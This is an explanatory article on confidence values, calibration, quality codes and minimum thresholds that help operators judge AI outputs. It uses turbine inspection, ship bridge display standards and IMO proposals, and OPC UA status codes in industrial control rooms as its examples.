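# Showing operators how far to trust an AI output: confidence values, quality values and minimum thresholds

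## What confidence, accuracy and quality figures mean

Many AI systems that classify images, detect faults or make forecasts give a figure for how likely each output is to be correct. Some also give a figure showing whether the photograph, recording or sensor reading behind the output was good enough to support a judgement. Both figures are for the operator, the person who uses the output while doing a task and can act on it, check it or reject it.

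Take an invented case. A drone photographs the blades of wind turbines, and a model sorts each photograph under one of four labels: crack, erosion, lightning damage or no damage. The engineer on duty sees this line on a screen:

> Crack. Confidence 90%. Image quality: poor (motion blur).

"Crack" is the inference, the output of a trained model for one input. The 90% is a confidence value, a figure meant to show how likely this one output is to be correct. "Poor" is a quality value, a figure or status that shows whether the input was good enough to support any output.

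The quality status can disagree with the label and the confidence value because it comes from a separate check of the photograph, for instance of its sharpness. The model produces the label and the confidence value together, dividing 100% among the four labels whatever the photograph shows. It has no label for "too blurred to tell" unless the designers add one. A smear of dirt that resembles the cracks in the training photographs can therefore get 90%, even in a photograph where no human inspector could make out a crack. Some designs mark such an output as doubtful, and stricter ones mark it as invalid, which means the engineer must not use it.

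### One output and the whole system

The sales brochure for the turbine system may carry another number, the accuracy figure: the share of outputs that were correct in a stated test. It describes the system over a whole set of photographs and cannot tell the engineer which outputs to doubt. Suppose the maker ran the system on 1,000 sharp photographs of blades whose true condition inspectors had established by hand, with these results:

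| Confidence value | Outputs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 50% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The accuracy figure is (400 + 210 + 120) / 1,000, or 73%. An engineer who knew only this figure would trust every output equally, although accuracy ranges from 60% to 80% across the groups.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches results. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition, which is that among all outputs with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, of 100 outputs marked 80%, about 80 should be right. The turbine system is well calibrated only in its middle confidence group. It is overconfident in the top group, where outputs marked 90% are right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the bottom group.

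The common summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group, take the gap between the share correct and the average confidence, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of all outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

For the turbine system this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07, so a stated confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. The calculation needs absolute values because the errors at the two ends have opposite signs and would otherwise partly cancel. They do cancel in the average confidence over all 1,000 outputs, which is 76%, only three points above the accuracy figure.

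Real systems produce confidence values all along the scale, so an analyst has to sort them into bins before calculating ECE. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the choice of bins can change the result and that small test sets make it unstable. A low ECE also does not make the values useful. A system that attached 73% to every photograph in the table would have an ECE of zero but would not help the engineer choose which ones to check.

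Developers often leave out calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models (large, reusable models for satellite and aerial images) and found no calibration measure in any paper.

### Where the confidence value comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

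value for label k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The label with the largest value becomes the output, and that value becomes the confidence. The values look like probabilities because they add up to 1, but only a comparison with actual results can show whether they match how often the labels are correct. A chatbot's free-text answer has no single score of this kind, so developers estimate its confidence in other ways.

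Guo and colleagues made that comparison and found that the networks of their day often had confidence values that did not match their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a standard test set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 0.049, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165 and was overconfident. They explain that training rewards a network for putting as much probability as possible on the right label. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can improve its training score only by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%, but its accuracy on new images does not rise as much. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less accurate.

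Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, and later results are more mixed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical results on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as models grow. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers and found that those built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. "Newer networks are overconfident" is therefore now a poor rule of thumb, and a buyer needs the calibration results for the particular system.

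The most popular correction is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

corrected value for label k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A temperature above 1 pulls the values closer together and lowers the confidence; one below 1 does the reverse. To find T, developers run the model on labelled photographs not used in training and choose the T that gives the true labels the highest probability overall (formally, the lowest average negative logarithm of that probability). Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. For the 110-layer network, this division cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

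A single temperature can only lower all the confidence values or raise them all, though, and the turbine system's highest values are too high while its lowest are too low. If the three losing labels always share the remaining probability equally, the best temperature for the test above is about 1.19, which turns 90% into 84%, 70% into 63% and 50% into 46%. The top group moves closer to its observed share of correct answers, the other two move further away, and the ECE stays at 0.07. Histogram binning, a cruder method, would replace each group's confidence with its observed share, 80%, 70% and 60%, and would fit this test perfectly. Guo and colleagues still found that temperature scaling worked better than binning on their image tasks, where the networks needed little more than a single adjustment.

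There also have to be enough set-aside photographs that the model gets some of them wrong. Mattei and Loureiro show that if it gets them all right, the fitting procedure drives the temperature towards zero and every confidence value towards 100%. They suggest guarding against this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

### When conditions change

Temperature scaling assumes that the set-aside photographs come from the same mix as the ones the system will judge later. Fog or a new camera breaks that assumption by causing what is called dataset shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty estimates under dataset shift.

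In a recent study, Lehmann and colleagues put the same simple classifier on top of 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) and fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images in five grades of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third grade of cloud and 15% at the fifth, while confidence fell much less. Temperature scaling did not correct this for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, because the temperature had been fitted on images without cloud. Their ECE at the third grade of cloud was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. Motion blur reduced accuracy less, to 66% at the third grade and 47% at the fifth.

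Passing the least confident tenth of outputs to a person improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew, because too many of the errors had high confidence. About one output in ten was wrong with a confidence above 90%, even among the images whose internal representation the corruption had shifted most.

These corruptions were artificial, and the encoders stayed frozen while only the small classifier on top was trained, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes, such as a different mammography scanner or another laboratory's tissue stain, and reached more hopeful conclusions. Averaging several separately trained networks helped, and so did adding a few unrelated images to the data used to fit the correction. Lehmann and colleagues saw only inconsistent gains from averaging, but they averaged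 five small classifiers on one shared encoder, so any weakness in the encoder remained. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under changed conditions often meant worse calibration under the usual ones.

Blur can cause a problem that better fitting cannot fix. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes inputs that merely look different from inputs that contain less information about the answer. A crack photographed in evening light is still in the picture, but heavy motion blur may remove a hairline crack entirely. Temperature scaling cannot help in that case, because it only redistributes probability and cannot create a signal where none exists, as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out. This is the best argument for a quality value that does not depend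 on the classifier's confidence. Lehmann and colleagues also suggest basing decisions to withhold an output on signals other than the model's own confidence.

### Setting a minimum threshold

A minimum threshold is the confidence or quality value below which a system marks an output, withholds it or sends the case to a person (deferral). A threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an output.

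With no threshold, the turbine system has a coverage of 100% and the engineer receives 270 wrong labels. With a threshold of 70%, the system shows 800 of the 1,000 outputs, of which 610 are correct, so coverage is 80%, accuracy is 76.25%, and the engineer receives 190 wrong labels. At 90%, it shows 500 outputs, of which 400 are correct, so coverage is 50%, accuracy is 80%, and the engineer receives 100 wrong labels. Raising the threshold helps here despite the poor calibration, because outputs with higher confidence are still more often correct. Withheld labels can be kept as lower-confidence candidates for an expert, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes for identifying molecules.

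Which threshold is right depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, R the cost of having a person review it, and E the cost of acting on a wrong one. Assume for now that review catches every error. Showing the output without review costs (1 − p) × E on average, and reviewing it costs R. Showing is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is less than R, which rearranges to:

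show the output when p > 1 − R / E

With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 16, the threshold is 1 − 2/16, or 87.5%. Textbooks call this way of setting the threshold Chow's rule. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated the machine reading of worn and smudged print as a decision under preassigned costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the confidence value only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

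The turbine system shows the 500 outputs in its top group without review because they have a confidence value of 90%, above the threshold of 87.5%. This would be the right choice if 90% of them were correct, since 50 errors at 16 each would cost 800, while reviewing all 500 outputs would cost 1,000. But the group contains 100 errors, so showing it without review costs 1,600, which is 600 more than reviewing it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities fed into it are wrong.

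The other 500 outputs go to review either way, which costs another 1,000 and brings the total under the rule to 2,600. Ignoring the confidence values and reviewing all 1,000 photographs would cost 2,000. Temperature scaling, which left the ECE at 0.07, would have prevented this mistake by lowering the top group's confidence to 84%, below the threshold, and so sending it to review. Anyone choosing a system for use with a threshold should ask what share of the outputs just above that threshold are correct, which matters more here than the overall ECE.

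The assumption that review catches every error is optimistic. A reviewer who sees "crack, 90%" before looking at the photograph is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias leads to over-reliance, which means following a wrong output; under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. In the top group, review is cheaper only if reviewers miss no more than 37 of the 100 errors. If they miss 38, the cost is 1,000 + 38 × 16 = 1,608, and review no longer saves money. Experiments are needed to measure how much people rely on well and badly calibrated scores.

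### How often an alarm is right

Alarms bring in a further quantity, the base rate: how common the condition is among all the cases examined. Suppose the turbine company adds an alarm for cracks so serious that the turbine must stop, and that 1 photograph in 1,000 shows one. The alarm sounds for 95% of these cracks and, falsely, for 2% of all other photographs. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

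share of alarms that are right = (b × d) / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Among 100,000 photographs, 100 show a serious crack, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also sounds falsely for 1,998 of the other 99,900. So 95 of its 2,093 alarms are right, about 4.5%. An engineer who reads the brochure's 95% as the chance that an alarm is real overestimates that chance about twentyfold.

The accuracy figure does not help here, because this alarm is right on 98% of photographs, while one that never sounded would be right on 99.9%. The alarm is still useful, since the estimated chance of a serious crack rises from 0.1% to 4.5% when it sounds. That is enough to justify a second photograph but not nearly enough to justify stopping the turbine. It also means about 21 false alarms for each true one, which could lead an engineer to dismiss them all.

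The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, even if the alarm itself stays the same. If the company flies the drone only after lightning strikes, and one photograph in ten then shows a serious crack, 84% of alarms are correct. An operator therefore cannot judge how far to trust an alarm from the detection rate without also knowing the base rate.

### A percentage of what?

Even a well-calibrated figure can mislead a reader who misunderstands what it refers to. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They offered three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but there was no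 majority for it in any of the four European cities. Respondents there most often chose 30% of the time, and most often picked the meteorologists' reading as the least appropriate of the three. Some people in New York and Berlin offered a fourth reading, that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain.

People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the right reading somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.2. Most respondents could understand the 30% itself. They did not know the reference class, the set of cases over which the percentage counts, and a forecast about one particular day does not name it. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients of a 30–50% chance of sexual problems from the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have problems, but many of them thought that something would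 go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

"Crack, 90%" is also ambiguous. The engineer could take it to mean that the mark on the blade is 90% similar to a crack, or that the crack runs along 90% of the visible edge. Apple's design guidance for apps similarly criticizes showing only "97% match" beside a song, because the figure doesn't help people choose. It advises designers not to show confidence values if they are unsure how those values relate to the quality of results.

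A reference class can also be too broad for the case at hand. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth discussed methods that output a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one 95% of the time. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the guarantee could hold even if the sets missed the right label every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of cases. An operator who works mainly with one old type of blade therefore needs the figure for that type.

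Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names the reference class and rules out the common misreadings. For the turbine screen, the added text could be: "In our test, 80 of every 100 photographs marked 90% had the right label. The 90% does not describe the size of the damage, and the test included no blurred photographs."

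## Ship navigation: marking data as doubtful or invalid

Ships' bridges had rules for showing doubtful data long before they had AI. The officer on watch relies on many readings that nobody can check by eye, such as a satellite position, a speed or the course of a ship beyond the horizon. In December 2004 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted common rules for displaying such readings in resolution MSC.191(79), *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays*. The rules apply to displays installed from July 2008. Their general principles cover every display on the bridge, including those of equipment for which IMO has no separate standard.

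The resolution only recommends these rules to governments, but they have more force in practice because SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires navigation systems to have type approval (official certification of a design) and meet the appropriate performance standards.

### Yellow for doubtful, red for invalid

A display should show the source of each piece of information, its validity and, "where possible", its integrity. Validity is whether the data is usable. Integrity is the nearest maritime term to a quality value. A later IMO standard defines integrity as a system's ability to supply information within the specified accuracy and to alert the user in time "when the system should be used with caution or not at all".

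The display has to mark invalid and low-integrity information clearly, in words or colours, in figures, or in both ways. IMO expressly allows absolute or percentage values, so a maker may print "±30 m" or "60%" beside a reading, but no rule requires a figure. If the display uses colour coding, yellow marks low integrity and red marks invalid information. Colour may not do this alone: the designer has to combine it with another feature, such as shape or size. The full scheme has four levels:

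| Status | Visual marking | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that nobody has acknowledged | Flashing red | Yes |
| Acknowledged alarm, or invalid information | Steady red | None |
| Warning, for example of low integrity | Yellow | None, unless IMO specifies otherwise |
| Normal | None needed, green optional | None |

An invalid speed reading therefore appears in the same steady red as a collision alarm the officer has already acknowledged, which is one reason the second feature matters.

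Ships broadcast their identity, position and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). When a display gives details of one of these ships, the rules require it to include the quality of the reported position and mark absent items as missing. If a ship's signal stops, a special symbol stays at its last known position and an alarm sounds. An electronic chart must warn the officer when they zoom in beyond the scale of the underlying data, because the enlarged picture looks more precise than the data allows. The display must also show when the picture has frozen, because a frozen picture can look live.

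These colours are still in force. IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-related Information* (2019) changed the rules on layout, terms and icons but not the colours. IEC (2021), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, specifies the methods and required results for laboratory tests of bridge displays against these rules.

### What the equipment does with marked data

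A colour helps only an officer who is looking at the screen. Equipment such as an autopilot needs the same information in a form it can process. Resolution MSC.252(83) deals with this for integrated navigation systems, which combine at least route monitoring and collision avoidance. Under IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007), data passes through three checks:

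1. **Validity.** The system should not use data that fails its validity check for any function that depends on it, unless another IMO standard specifically allows this. The officer gets a warning if the system was using the data, and at least a caution if it was not.
2. **Plausibility.** The system checks whether a value lies in the normal range for its type. A container ship's speed of 140 knots would fail, and the system should not use it.
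3. **Integrity.** The system compares data from at least two independent sensors or sources, if the ship has them. Two satellite receivers that put the ship 300 m apart would both pass the plausibility check and fail this one.

The system then marks each data item with its source and the results of the three checks, so that every later function can test whether the item meets that function's requirements. The manual has to explain how the system marks "valid, doubtful and invalid data".

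IMO bars doubtful data from automatic control, including the autopilot, but the officer gets a warning and may still look at the reading. Data is doubtful if it fails the integrity check or if there is no second source to check it against. In the terms of the previous section, this is a form of deferral, and the threshold depends on who or what will use the output.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995, about 17 miles off course, after neither its officers nor its autopilot responded to a mark on its position data. The cable of its satellite antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed, and showed the letters "DR" on its small screen. The autopilot kept steering by these positions as if they came from satellites, and the officers missed the letters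 for more than a day.

Under the 2007 standard, when a sensor fails, the system should give an alert, name an alternative sensor if there is one, and permanently show which input has failed and which fallback is in use. The system also removes only the information that the failure affects. For instance, if it loses the ship's heading, the chart drops the line that shows where the bow points but still shows the ship's position and direction of movement over the ground.

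A warning that nobody acknowledges becomes an alarm after 60 seconds, unless the user has set another time or the equipment has its own rule. Under the same standard, manufacturers are to reduce the number of high-priority alerts and provide an explanation of each alert on request. IEC (2012), a separate standard, also covers these systems, including validity, integrity and the handling of alerts.

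### How a satellite receiver checks its position

A satellite receiver can go further than comparing two readings by calculating a limit on its own error. It measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance. It must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so four satellites are enough for a position but leave no way to check it. With a fifth, the receiver can detect one badly wrong distance, because no position fits all five. A sixth usually lets it identify the faulty signal and leave it out. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

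The arithmetic is easier with one unknown, so suppose a ship is moving along a straight channel and its receiver has five independent measurements of the ship's position along the channel. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 6 m. The receiver displays the average of the five measurements and checks it in four steps.

1. It calculates five more averages, leaving out a different measurement each time.
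2. It compares each of these with the displayed position. If nothing is faulty, the difference has a standard deviation of √(6²/4 − 6²/5), or 1.34 m. The receiver raises an alarm if any difference exceeds four times this figure, 5.4 m. Ordinary errors alone would push a given comparison over that line about once in 16,000 times.
3. It works out how wrong the displayed position could be without an alarm. Suppose one measurement is faulty. The average that leaves it out is unaffected and has a standard deviation of 6/√4, or 3 m, so it almost always lies within 4 × 3 = 12 m of the truth. Without an alarm, the displayed position is within 5.4 m of that average. It is therefore within 17.4 m of the truth. This bound is the protection level.
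4. It compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error the user can tolerate. If the alert limit is 25 m, the position is usable.

For n measurements with standard deviation σ, the formula for this example is:

protection level = 4σ × [√(1/(n − 1)) + √(1/(n − 1) − 1/n)]

Now suppose a cliff blocks some of the signals:

| Measurements | Protection level | With an alert limit of 25 m |
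|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.4 m | Usable |
| 4 | 20.8 m | Usable |
| 3 | 26.8 m | Flagged |

The receiver flags the position in the last row even if the three measurements agree to within a metre. The position may well be right, but with so few measurements a fault could shift it by more than 25 m without triggering the alarm.

A fault triggers the other kind of flag. If one of five measurements is wrong by 40 m, it shifts the displayed position by 8 m. The average of the other four does not move, so the two positions differ by about 8 m and the alarm sounds. A fault of 20 m shifts the position by only 4 m, so it would probably go undetected but do little harm. An integrated navigation system has to warn the officer both when a check fails and when no check is possible, and each flag covers one of these cases.

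Real receivers solve for all four unknowns together, so the positions of the satellites in the sky affect how much each signal counts. Designers also choose the multipliers to suit the risk they will accept, and several versions of the test exist. In all of them, the receiver flags a position when the figure is too high, which is the opposite of how a minimum confidence threshold works.

### What the bound assumes

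The 17.4 m figure is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are correct, including the assumed size of ordinary errors. If the true standard deviation were 10 m, the absence of an alarm would guarantee accuracy only to 5.4 + 4 × 5 = 25.4 m, which is over the limit. The receiver would still calculate 17.4 m and pass the position as usable.

The calculation also assumes that no more than one measurement is faulty and that the errors are independent. If all five measurements are wrong by 40 m in the same direction, every average moves by 40 m, the differences stay small and no alarm sounds. Spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, can cause this. Detecting the error requires an outside source, such as radar or a bearing on a lighthouse.

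### Why an object detector has no protection level

A neural network connected to a camera on the mast can label objects on the horizon as ships, buoys or small craft. It can attach a confidence value to each label, but no one can turn that value into a bound like the 17.4 m.

The main obstacle is that engineers have no error model for image-recognition networks. Errors in satellite distances have a fairly short list of physical causes, such as clock errors and atmospheric delays, which engineers have measured for decades. They have no comparable list for a network that labels a fishing boat against a low sun as a buoy. How often that happens depends on the sea, the light and the training images. A test can show how often labels with 90% confidence were right, but that result may not hold in fog or with a dirty lens, as described in the previous section.

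There is also little redundancy in a single image. A developer could run five networks on it and compare their answers, but glare would affect all five, much as spoofing affects every satellite measurement. And a label has no equivalent of being 8 m off. A position with a small error is still useful, whereas a kayak labelled as a wave is simply wrong. (The estimated bearing of the kayak could have an error bound, since it is a measurement.)

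Missed objects are the worst case for any marking scheme. If a network misses a kayak, it produces no label or confidence value, so the display has nothing to colour yellow. At best, the display can report a problem with the input, for instance that glare covers a third of the camera's view and the system cannot search that area.

If the bridge's radar and AIS both show a ship where the camera shows one, the three sources support each other, and IMO's integrity check works much as it does for positions. But a small wooden boat may carry no AIS and return only a weak radar echo. An officer would most want a camera for this kind of object, and the camera may be the only source that detects it.

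Read literally, the existing rules already cover this case. The 2004 standard applies to all bridge displays, so the screen should give the camera as the source and show the validity of the detection. It should show integrity only "where possible", so a maker could argue that nobody can establish the integrity of a label. If the camera is part of an integrated navigation system, the 2007 standard would bar automatic control from using a detection that has no second source, and would require a warning. If the system made 20 such detections an hour, the officer would get a warning every three minutes on average, and any warning not acknowledged within a minute would normally become an alarm.

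Withholding the less certain detections would reduce the number of warnings, but a high threshold is hard to justify at sea because missing a boat is much worse than looking unnecessarily. By the rule in the previous section, if a missed boat is 500 times as bad as a look through binoculars, looking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a boat is above 0.2%. But an officer who has found nothing at the last 50 warnings may not look properly at the next. A reasonable compromise would be to mark weak detections in yellow and add sound only for those close to the ship's path.

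### The European Union's proposal

The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) contains a draft submission to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee on behalf of all 27 EU member states and the Commission. The draft proposes that IMO write a recommendation on performance standards for AI in navigational and communication equipment.

The draft standards cover the bridge and radio equipment that SOLAS requires. Examples include radar that classifies objects with AI, electronic charts that use AI to warn of grounding, traffic analysis based on AIS, and software that sorts distress calls by priority. The standards would apply only where the AI performs a safety function, meaning that its failure would endanger people, property or the marine environment. They would not require any ship to carry AI, but a manufacturer that built AI into its equipment would have to show at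 type approval that it met the standards.

According to the draft, IMO's existing standards do not cover the quality of training data, the model or the conditions for deploying it safely. A system may be reliable in the situations it was trained on but fail in extreme weather, with a degraded sensor or when it meets an unfamiliar type of ship. Certifiers have no common standard, so they either reject applications or approve equipment using different criteria. As an example of private rule-making already under way, the European Commission points to DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies them), which has launched its own class notations for autonomous shipping.

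According to the draft, if a crew cannot see how a system reaches its outputs, automation bias may lead them to accept wrong data without question, or distrust may lead them to ignore valid warnings. The passage cites no accident or experiment for either effect. The *Royal Majesty* is a fair example of the first, though its equipment was much simpler than AI.

The draft asks that standards cover five areas:

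- a structured process for managing risk;
- the quality and control of data;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- human oversight and transparency;
- records that allow investigators to reconstruct key events.

Under the fourth heading, operators should be able to understand and monitor the system's behaviour and intervene effectively. An annex on the human element adds that outputs should be transparent, explainable and timely enough to support a decision, and that manufacturers may have to document the system's behaviour and limitations. It also says the standards would reduce mental effort for seafarers, but gives no trial results to support this.

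The main text argues that safe operation depends on crews trained to spot anomalies, but the annex says the standards would not directly require training and might only inform later rules on it.

The draft has no provision for a confidence value or an integrity mark on each output, or for a minimum below which the system must flag or withhold an output. This is its main weakness in addressing the two dangers it describes, automation bias and ignored warnings. Operators should trust the system less in the first case and more in the second, and a general account of how it works cannot show which is needed for a particular echo on the screen. A mark on each detection could help with both dangers, if it were reliable. IMO's 2004 rules already set the colours for such a mark, but not a method for deciding when an AI label deserves yellow or red. A performance standard could provide that method,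 for instance by setting the test results a detector must achieve in fog, glare and darkness.

### What the committee decided

The Maritime Safety Committee met from 13 to 22 May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists no AI proposal among the requests for new work. Under "any other business", the committee took up a paper in which Austria and other co-sponsors argued for developing performance standards urgently. Unlike the Commission's draft, the paper also covered ship systems outside navigation and radio.

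Delegates who spoke agreed that the subject was important, but the report records the view that a formal proposal at the next meeting would be premature. It also records a call for a broader scope. Companies on shore already use AI widely to support ships, and coastal and port states have their own concerns about the equipment.

The committee noted the paper but approved no new work. It invited interested states and organisations to join the co-sponsors in proposing a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment at a future session. At the same meeting, despite general support for making AIS information more reliable, IMO turned down a request to revise its guidelines on using AIS and invited a revised request. Reliable AIS data also makes an AI system's camera detections easier to check.

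The committee did adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The Commission argues in its draft that this code will not provide adequate procedures for assessing the reliability, transparency or human oversight of AI in bridge equipment.

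The EU is still pursuing the idea. El Estrecho Digital's *La UE propone a la OMI normas específicas para la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Spanish press report from September, describes a plan for the committee to open a work programme and have international standards ready before 2029. The committee's next session is provisionally set for 14 to 18 December 2026.

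## Industrial control rooms: quality codes and AI recommendations

Power stations, refineries and waterworks mark doubtful readings much as ships do, but they send the mark with the data. Many plants use OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture), a standard for exchanging readings between equipment and software from different makers. A program called the server supplies the readings to other programs, called clients, which include the operator's screen and any AI model that takes its inputs from the plant. Each reading comes with a value, a timestamp and a status code.

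The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, sorts the status codes into three levels:

| Status | Meaning | Rule for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The value is of good quality | May use it |
| Uncertain | The quality is in doubt | Use it with care |
| Bad | The value is not usable | Never use it |

Every client has to check the level before using a value. The rest of the code can give the reason for that level. In the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, "Bad_SensorFailure" means the sensor has failed, while "Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable" means the connection has failed and the value is the last good one. A Bad reading comes with an empty value, so no client can use an old number by mistake. These codes are part of an international standard. IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2025) is the latest edition of the part on plant data.

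A status of Good does not guarantee that a value is live, recent or accurate. The OPC Foundation's *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server that does not support status information to return Good for every value. If a technician disconnects an input and types in a number, that number is also marked Good, with a longer code that a client may ignore. Under OPC UA, the client has to identify old readings from their timestamps. A device can mark only the faults it detects, so a thermometer that has drifted by five degrees may report Good for months.

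### One failed sensor

Suppose a thermometer in a chemical reactor sends one reading a minute and the server averages every ten readings. Seven minutes into one interval, a wire breaks. The first seven readings are Good, and the last three are Bad and empty. The average of the good ones is 182 °C. To give this average a status, the server follows the steps in the OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2.1 General*:

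1. It works out the share of Bad readings, here 30%. If this reaches a limit named PercentDataBad, the average is Bad.
2. Otherwise it works out the share of Good readings, here 70%. If this reaches a second limit, PercentDataGood, the average is Good.
3. If neither share reaches its limit, the average is Uncertain.

Both limits are 100% by default, according to the OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General*, but a plant can change them. The same broken wire can then produce any of the three results:

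| PercentDataBad | PercentDataGood | Status of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Uncertain |
| 25% | 100% | Bad |
| 50% | 70% | Good |

These limits are minimum thresholds for quality, and they matter most in the last row, where the operator sees an ordinary 182 °C although the reactor may have been heating up unobserved for three minutes. With the default limits, the average is Uncertain. Ten minutes later, all the readings in the interval are Bad and the field on the screen is empty. OPC UA governs the data but not how it is displayed, so the plant's display designers decide whether and how to mark an Uncertain value.

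A reactor with three thermometers would be safer. If the temperature calculation needs three good readings and has only two, the result gets its own quality code, "Uncertain_SubNormal", and the operator still has a temperature to work with.

### What happens to the status inside an AI model

Now suppose an AI model estimates the purity of the product from 40 plant readings, including the reactor temperature. The temperature field is empty, but most models need a number for every input. Developers often fill such a gap with the last good reading, here 182 °C. The model then calculates the purity, and the screen shows "Purity 98.6%", which looks the same as an estimate made with all 40 current readings.

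The status disappears at this step unless the developer has written code to carry it forward. The new output may even be marked Good, since the calculation ran without an error. A confidence value would not reveal the problem either, because the model calculates it from the same filled-in number. As with the blurred photographs of turbine blades, the warning has to come from a separate check of the input.

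The simplest remedy is to give each output the worst status among its inputs. The OPC Foundation's *5.4 Aggregate details* lists an OPC UA calculation, "WorstQuality", that does this for a single reading over time. The rule is too strict when an output has many inputs. If each of the 40 readings is less than Good 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of them is less than Good 33% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Operators would see the purity estimate marked as doubtful for all of that time, often because of a sensor that hardly affects it.

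A developer could instead test how much the missing reading matters. The software would run the model several times with temperatures across the plausible range, say from 170 °C to 195 °C. If the purity estimate stays between 98.4% and 98.7%, the operator can still use it. If it varies between 91% and 99%, the software should mark it Bad and withhold the number. The test is only as reliable as the model, whose training data may not have included some of these combinations of readings, but it bases the mark on how much the missing reading affects the output.

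### The guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published it on 3 December 2025 with seven other government agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

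The agencies want staff to know what to do when an AI output is invalid. They suggest training staff to check outputs against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also warn that heavy reliance on AI can weaken the manual skills that operators need when the AI fails. For example, an operator who has relied on the purity estimate for two years will struggle to run the reactor without it when the thermometer breaks.

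Plants should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below a required level. The agencies advise particular caution where AI controls equipment directly, since a problem can grow before an operator notices it. They give no figures for the thresholds, and performance can be hard to measure in time to act. In their fictional example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A plant would have to wait a month to learn whether a prediction was right, and would never find out if it replaced the generator at once. The status of the inputs is available immediately, so a sensible fallback rule would also use it.

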